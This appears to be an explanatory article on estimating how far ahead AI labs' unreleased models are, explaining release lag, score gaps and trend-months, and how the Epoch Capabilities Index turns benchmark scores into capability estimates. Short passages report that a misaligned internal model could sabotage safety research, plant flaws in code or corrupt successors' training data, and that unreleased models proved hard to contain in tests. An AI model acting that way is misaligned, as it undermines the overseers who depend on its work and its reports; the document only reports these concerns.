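# Estimating how far ahead an AI lab's unreleased model is, using the Epoch Capabilities Index and internal research benchmarks

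## Unreleased models and what it means to be ahead

AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, usually use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. An unreleased model, or internal model, is a trained model that the lab uses or tests itself but has not made generally available. Some are released weeks or months later, and others never are. Labs usually use a model in-house before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of the European Union's AI law, gives recent examples: Anthropic appears to have done this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5.

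Outsiders cannot run an internal model, so they estimate its strength from whatever the lab publishes, which may be a few test scores or a point on a chart, like those Anthropic drew for three unreleased models in December 2026. They place the model on a scale that includes public models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. They then convert the model's distance from the public ones into months of ordinary progress. The estimate depends on what the lab chose to measure and on what "ahead" means, and people who argue about the gap often mean different things by that word.

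### Why labs hold models back

Part of the delay comes from the extra work that a public release requires. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists building filters against misuse, designing the product, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and the press, and training the model further for uses the lab doesn't need itself, such as designing slides. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

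A worrying test result can lengthen the delay before release. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September, the company announced a broad release but initially limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Insiders can therefore have access to capabilities that customers lack even after a model is public.

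Some unreleased models were never meant to be sold. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than Mythos 5, then the company's top model, but that Anthropic had no plans to release. Staff used both models heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions of this kind.

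Labs have commercial reasons both to withhold a model and to release it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about models good enough to speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. In 12 interviews, participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to withhold a model, since releasing it also helps the lab's rivals. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. A few worried about distillation, in which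 someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. As a reason for release, participants in ten interviews mentioned that labs depend on revenue and investors, which makes withholding a model expensive.

Those answers are forecasts from a small group (182 people were invited), but by 2026 at least one lab was openly describing the competitive motive. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, OpenAI's coding product, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while the public did not have it. Sottiaux wrote that it had raised productivity so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes the remark in *Living One Model Ahead* and asks whether such a private lead compounds, with each unreleased model helping to build the next before competitors have caught up with the last.

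### Why outsiders want to know the gap

People who study regulation are concerned about the same possibility. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a lab's decision to use its best model for research shapes what it will sell next and how soon, while nobody outside the lab can examine that decision. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. The paper recommends that labs report how internal models score on a few public tests, so that third parties can notice a jump in ability.

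The law requires less than that. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they use a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a lab must disclose about its internal deployments. Labs also have a business reason to disclose little. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some internal measurements in November 2026, he conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

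On November 24, the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

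"Far more powerful" is an unquantified description from unnamed people. Results that the companies have made public partly support it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In September, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". But it is hard to estimate from such results how far ahead a model is. Roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model, each working on its own part of the task) ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the result reflects the computing power OpenAI used as well as the quality of the model.

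The gap has also come up in the debate about how to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. One of its ideas is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to develop a stronger one. Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day version for itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

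On December 2, Patel proposed an amendment that would bar a model from helping to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. The reasoning is that if a lab does not trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, it has even less reason to let the model build the next one, where a hidden fault could pass into every later generation. The rule would not force a lab to release everything it trains, and released models could still refuse to do advanced AI research.

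Patel also expects the gap to widen if nobody intervenes. Release takes effort that a lab in a hurry would rather spend on research, and the lab's own use of its models is growing. Patel cites an investment firm's leaked letter, according to which Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. In the LessWrong post *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) found most of the essay persuasive but thought that a period of public use without incidents might be weak evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. This doubt seems reasonable, since customers would use the model for different work from the work the rule is meant to make safe.

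### How labs train and measure models

A lab trains a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

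Training after pretraining can add a lot of capability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore release a much stronger model without repeating the pretraining.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate those models. Saturation therefore most affects the models whose capabilities outsiders most want to estimate. Anthropic wrote in its risk report for Model 2 that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

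One fixed set of tests also can't cover the whole history of the field. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as the product of a particular era, because a test that separated the models of 2023 is trivial for those of 2026, and the models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on many newer tests. The usual remedy is a composite index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number and so puts old and new models on the same scale even if they share few tests. The ECI does this by jointly estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models.

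### Three meanings of "ahead"

Someone who calls a lab "three months ahead" may mean release timing or model ability. The *release lag* is the time between a model becoming usable inside the lab and its public release. The *score gap* is the difference in ability between two models, measured in index points. *Trend-months* convert the score gap into time by dividing it by the usual pace of progress among the best models.

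An invented case shows how far these two measures can diverge. Suppose that a lab's public model scores 150 on some index, and that the best models have been gaining 12 points a year, or one a month. Six weeks ago the lab finished a new model that scores 155, and staff have used it since. If the lab releases it today, the release lag is six weeks, but the score gap is five points, or five trend-months. The model can therefore be described as either six weeks or five months ahead, because one training run produced a gain that would ordinarily take the field five months. The reverse can also happen. A model that scores 151 after nine months in testing has a long release lag but a lead of only one trend-month.

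A lead of five trend-months is a distance measured at the past pace of progress. That pace changes, so competitors may need more or less than five months to catch up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This suggests that, at least on that measure, a month in late 2026 brings more progress than a month in 2024 did. In the invented case, if the pace doubles to two points a month, the same five-point gap shrinks to two and a half trend-months, while a constant release lag of three months conceals six points of progress instead of three. Patel likewise argues that as the labs' progress speeds up, the same calendar gap between internal and public models represents a larger gap in ability.

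The release lag has no clear starting point, because staff begin using a model before the lab has finished it. Anthropic's Mythos model, for instance, was already in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. The lag also has no end date for a model the lab does not intend to release, such as Model 2, although one could still measure its score gap.

People can easily disagree about how far ahead a lab is because some are measuring time and others capability. The public may wait only a few weeks for a new model, but the length of the wait doesn't indicate how much more capable that model will be. For anyone worried about what a model can do inside the lab, the difference in capability matters more. A short wait is reassuring only if each new model is a modest improvement on the last.

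### Ahead of whom

All these measures compare two models, so the result depends on the choice of the second one. The easiest comparison, and the one the Axios sources were making, is between a lab's internal model and its own public model. This is little evidence of where the lab stands relative to other labs, because they have internal models too. Liberty notes that Google, Meta and SpaceX AI may have good unreleased models.

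In the same hypothetical example, suppose a rival's public model scores 152 and its internal model scores 158. The first lab's internal model, at 155, is five points above its own public model and three above the rival's public model, but three below the rival's internal model. An outsider who knows the first lab's internal score but not the rival's would wrongly conclude that the first lab is ahead.

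People inside the industry describe the leads over rivals as short. In remarks quoted by Lotz, Amodei defended a six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in how the delay looks, but he can also see one of the hidden models. Observers without such access disagree even about which lab is ahead. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, expected Anthropic's best internal models to speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. A reader objected that OpenAI's coding models seemed smarter on hard problems, but was judging from the public ones.

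## How the Epoch Capabilities Index scores a model

Benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and in the early data behind the ECI, any single test could distinguish only models within a narrow range of ability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Meta's small Llama 2-7B scored 17% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of harder competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, which is harder still, GPT-5 scored only 25%.

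The ECI places all these models on one scale with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. In the ECI, the students are AI models and the exams are whole benchmarks.

### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%, so a model with an ECI of 145 has an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145. The slope, a, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. The curve is S-shaped, flattening as it approaches 0% or 100%.

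If p is the expected score, rearranging the formula gives the odds p/(1 − p) as e^(a(C − D)). Each extra point of capability therefore multiplies the odds by e^a, whatever the model's starting capability.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

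| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point increase in capability raises a model's score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. WeirdML measures capability less precisely over a much wider range. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a benchmark's difficulty as the level of capability at which it is most sensitive, and its slope as what determines how wide a range it covers.

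The formula can be rearranged to estimate capability from a score: C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/a. For example, a score of 59% on WeirdML corresponds to an ECI of about 150. Scores near 100% carry little information because small differences in score produce large differences in the estimate. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 index points, while going from 98% to 99% adds more than three. A few badly written questions could account for the difference between 98% and 99%.

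### Linking the tests

Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the same scores it uses to estimate model capabilities. This is possible because many models have scores on several benchmarks.

Suppose that two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the easier test and scored 50%, while model C took only the harder test and scored 50%. Model B took both, scoring 80% on the easier test and 20% on the harder one. By the formula, B is about 14 points above the easier test's difficulty, which equals A's capability, and about 14 points below the harder test's difficulty, which equals C's capability. C is therefore about 28 points stronger than A, although they have no test in common.

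The real calculation combines many such links. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An early version used 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

Benchmark scores determine only relative positions on the ECI scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with others, and a model at 165 is not 10% better than one at 150.

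Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, an online essay, objects that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right about capability in the everyday sense. The formula does guarantee, more narrowly, that a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds on any one benchmark by the same factor.

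### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. The researchers came from Epoch and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which it ran consistently, and others from outside sources with varying setups.

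The fit started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares routine then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. These two models are the ECI's anchors, set 20 points apart, so GPT-4's original score of 1.60 converts to about 125.

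Ho and colleagues first checked the formula's predictions against the actual scores. The predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues then compared the models' estimated capabilities with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data to compare.

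The paper also describes weaknesses that matter most for the newest models. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

### Could the index reveal a sudden acceleration?

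Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress, such as recursive self-improvement might cause. They simulated models whose true capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores from these values and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. Finally, they fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the strongest models and calculated the slope ratio, which is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. A ratio above a set threshold counted as a detection.

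With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations took only slightly less time to detect. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

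In simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the 38% rate, if an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in pace, and the method never misses a real doubling, a detection should raise the observer's estimate only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

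On real data, they found that the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of their threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the change to April 2024 and puts the acceleration at 90%. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The simulated delay of two to three months starts when the faster models appear in the data. If the acceleration began with a lab's unreleased models, outsiders would also have to wait for the lab to release them or publish their scores.

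### The Bayesian version of 2026

In November 2026, Epoch replaced the least-squares calculation with a Bayesian one (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A Bayesian calculation produces a range of plausible values for each unknown, with a probability for each part of the range. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

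The new version keeps the formula for the expected score and explicitly models how far actual scores scatter around it, using the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, s, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. For an expected score m, the standard deviation is 2s√(m(1 − m)), which shrinks as m approaches 0% or 100%. If s is 10 percentage points, for example, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%.

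The least-squares calculation gave an error of five percentage points the same weight everywhere on the scale. The new calculation weighs that error more heavily near the top of the scale than in the middle. It also gives consistent benchmarks more influence on a model's ECI than erratic ones.

The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes any score above 99.9% to 99.9% and any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises this step. The cutoff could matter because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a model with an expected score of 99.99% is 44 points above it. A model's other scores keep its estimate from moving that far, but the cutoff still affects how much a perfect score raises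 the estimate, and the strongest models have the most perfect scores.

Epoch also tightened the rule for including a model. The Rosetta Stone paper required at least four scores of any size, but a model now needs at least four normalised scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its other scores, including those near 0 or 1.

The published ECI is the mean of the model's range of plausible values. Epoch also publishes a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Given the data and the assumptions, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies inside the interval. Epoch sets the values of the two anchor models, so they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

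These intervals can be wide for a new model. An earlier version of the index put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so that interval covers about six months of progress.

### Comparing two models directly

Under the old method, readers could judge whether one model was stronger than another only by checking whether the intervals around their scores overlapped. This can mislead, because the errors in two models' scores are often correlated. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores are too high, but the difference between them changes much less than either score.

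The Bayesian calculation deals with this by producing many complete solutions (4,000 in a standard run), each with a value for every capability, difficulty and slope. The probability that one model is stronger than another is the share of solutions in which the first model has the higher capability.

Bogaart and colleagues report that, by this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In October, under the old method, Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166. When Epoch has tested two models well, a gap of about three points can therefore make it nearly certain which is more capable, even though the interval for a single model may be wider than that.

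The 99% applies to general capability as the index defines it. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) places Astra three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the two models performed about equally when Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Eleven tasks are too few to overturn the index's ranking, but a near-certain lead on the ECI does not guarantee better results in a particular job.

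### One model, several settings

Many models have adjustable settings for how long they reason before answering, and their scores depend on the setting. Epoch's early data listed each setting separately, so one model could have several scores for the same release date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it.

More reasoning did not always produce a higher ECI. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its medium reasoning setting and 149.6 at high, although it did better on OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath at high. Differences of a fraction of a point are probably noise.

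In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues took the best result when a model had scores from several evaluation settings. This fits the aim of measuring what a model can do at its best, but it slightly favours models tested in many settings, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Anyone comparing an internal model with a public one therefore needs to know which setting produced each score.

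### Why published values move

Epoch calculates all the values together, so new data about one model can change the ECI of others, even if nobody has retested them. For instance, if several new models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty falls, which somewhat lowers the scores of older models that did well on it.

Scores are safe to subtract only if they come from the same version of the index, because a model's score can change within weeks. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap of two points. By October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart, their scores had risen to 169 and 166, a gap of three. Subtracting Fable 5.1's older score from Astra's newer one would give a gap of five.

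Gaps between older models can also change. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 at its high setting in Epoch's early data and 147.1 in a later table. GPT-5 was fixed at 150 throughout, so the gap between the two models fell from almost six points to about three. Part of the change may come from how Epoch combines settings, because the later table has only one entry for o3.

The anchors can also cause the scores of the strongest models to move, because these models now lie far above both anchors. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data shrink the estimated distance between the anchors by 5% but leave the model's distance from GPT-5 unchanged on the original scale, Epoch has to stretch the scale to keep the anchors at 130 and 150. The model then moves from 170 to about 171. The effect is larger for models further from the anchors.

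Switching to the Bayesian method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and Bogaart and colleagues found no notable change for any frontier model.

### Who leads in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. The scores below come from Bogaart and colleagues, as of November 11, and from Mantell and Stewart, as of October 23, before Epoch announced the new method.

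| Model | Developer | ECI | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | November 11, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | November 11, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | October 23, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 | October 23, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 | October 23, 2026 |

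OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why most internal models have no ECI

Epoch estimates a model's capability from its benchmark scores alone, making no assumptions about its release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it. This keeps the index independent of expectations about progress, but Epoch cannot estimate the capability of a model that has no scores. For such a model, the calculation would return its starting assumption, which spreads the probability evenly over a very wide range.

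A lab that wanted outsiders to calculate an ECI for an internal model would have to publish at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on benchmarks in the index. A very strong model may score above 0.9 on so many of them that even a long list of results would not include four in that range.

An outsider with fewer scores can still use the formula backwards to estimate a model's ECI, but the estimate is rough. Suppose a lab reveals only its model's WeirdML score, which is 59%, and assume scores on this test typically scatter by 10 percentage points. The best estimate is an ECI of 150, but anything from 145 to 155 would be unsurprising. Four independent, equally noisy scores would halve that range.

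Epoch acknowledges that developers may choose to report results that flatter their models. For public models, it reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. Epoch can do neither for a model that only the lab can run. Anthropic's private version of the index includes unreleased models, but Anthropic runs the tests and decides which results to publish.

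## Turning a score gap into months

An outsider who has a model's index score can turn it into months in two ways. One is to look up when the public frontier, the best publicly available model at the time, first reached that score. The other is to divide the score gap by the frontier trend, which gives trend-months.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, illustrates both. In the data that Epoch AI used for its trend analysis of September 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3. The public frontier had passed that score on March 5, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the look-up puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. The best public model in mid-July, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, which is 5.2 points higher than Kimi K3. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, that gap also comes to 4.4 months.

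The two methods rarely agree so closely. The look-up can't be used for a model ahead of the public frontier, because no public model has reached its score yet. The hidden models that people most want to know about are usually ahead of the frontier, so their lead has to be estimated with the division.

### Looking up the date

Epoch has used the look-up mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the latest such result, on cybersecurity, to October 16, 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. That is between GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

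The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171 on the same scale. Converting the 11-point gap into months by division requires a trend from the same index as the gap. On the cybersecurity index, the frontier rose 14 points in the six months from GPT-5.4 to Astra, or about 28 points a year, so 11 points take less than five months. Using the general index's trend of 14 points a year would give more than nine months. The look-up avoids this problem because it doesn't use a trend.

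The look-up also works without an index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models directly on its own cybersecurity tests. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which put it four months behind. On longer exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which put it seven months behind.

The result also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. On the general index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, with an average score gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. Much of the difference comes from Epoch's generous rule. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed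 model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can pass this test even if its published score is lower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI has a similar discrepancy. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, but at 14 points a year, that gap would be six months.

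Other rules can give longer lags. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* treats every gap that an open model closes as having lasted until that model's release. One of its data points puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out.

The look-up is also sensitive to small differences in score, because the frontier rises in steps. It reached 150.0 in August 2025 with GPT-5, 150.3 in October with GPT-5 Pro and 153.1 in November with Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 149.9 therefore dates to August 7, while a score just above 150.3 dates to November 18. A difference of less than half a point, well within the noise, can change the answer by more than three months.

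### How Epoch fits the trend

The frontier trend is a straight line through the models that set a new record when released. Epoch fits one line to ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to 13 reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year, and the reasoning line rises 14. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, along with seven earlier ones it lists by name.

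The reasoning line begins in September 2024, almost five points above the non-reasoning line. Reasoning models therefore brought a sudden jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace, and faster progress afterwards.

The Epoch AI analysis that dated the speed-up to April 2024 fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models from December 2021 to December 2025, without separating them by type. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% ranges are wide, at 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace, 13 to 18 for the later one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

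The two halves of this line must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. A jump in September 2024 would make the line bend earlier and rise more steeply, which may partly explain why the later pace is 15.5 in this analysis and 14 in the other.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also supports the speed-up. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

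Epoch later re-estimated the recent pace at 16.6 points a year. The autumn releases probably account for much of the increase. Adding GPT-6 Astra (169) and Claude Fable 5.2 (174) to the 13 reasoning models and refitting the line gives a slope of about 16 points a year, although the scores come from different versions of the index.

Before the ECI had its present scale, the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues had already divided a score gap by the yearly rate of progress. It estimated that the frontier rose 0.55 units a year on its original scale, equivalent to about 13 ECI points. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so it concluded that the leading labs were less than a year apart, and probably only a few months.

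### Testing the division on known dates

Public models have known release dates, so anyone can compare trend-months with the actual time between releases. The scores below come from Epoch's September data.

| Models compared | Score gap | Trend-months at 14 points a year | Actual months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini to o1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
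| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.7 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 17.7 |

GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026. That gap equals ten months of progress at the trend rate, but the frontier covered it in eight and a half months. Most of the difference between those two times arises because GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line, while GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it.

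The scores of the 13 record-setting models are typically off the line by a little over one point, or about one month of progress. A comparison of two models includes the error in each, so being off by one or two months is normal, however long the gap is. That error is tolerable for a lead of a year and a half, but it can exceed a lead of one month.

As a recent example, suppose Anthropic had disclosed Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 the day before it released the model, when the best public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The five-point gap would have been 4.3 trend-months at 14 points a year, or 3.6 at 16.6 points a year. Astra had been public for only about two months, so the frontier gained those five points in about half the time the trend implies.

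An outsider could also compare Fable 5.2 with the trend line. The 14-point line was at about 168 in early November and would not reach 174 until April 2027, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it. This is slightly more than its lead over Astra, because Astra was also above the line. Anyone giving an estimate in months should therefore say whether it measures the lead over the best public model or over the trend.

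### From a benchmark score to months

Labs announce benchmark scores more often than index scores. Suppose a lab announces that its internal model scores 90% on a test on which its public model scores 85%. The ECI formula converts each score into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty. Subtracting one distance from the other cancels the difficulty and leaves only the slope:

score gap = [ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.85/0.15)] / slope = 0.46 / slope

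On a test with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, the gap is 2.2 index points, or 1.9 trend-months. On a test with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, it is 5.8 points, or five trend-months. The same announcement can therefore imply a lead of about two months or five, depending on the test's slope, which the lab may not mention.

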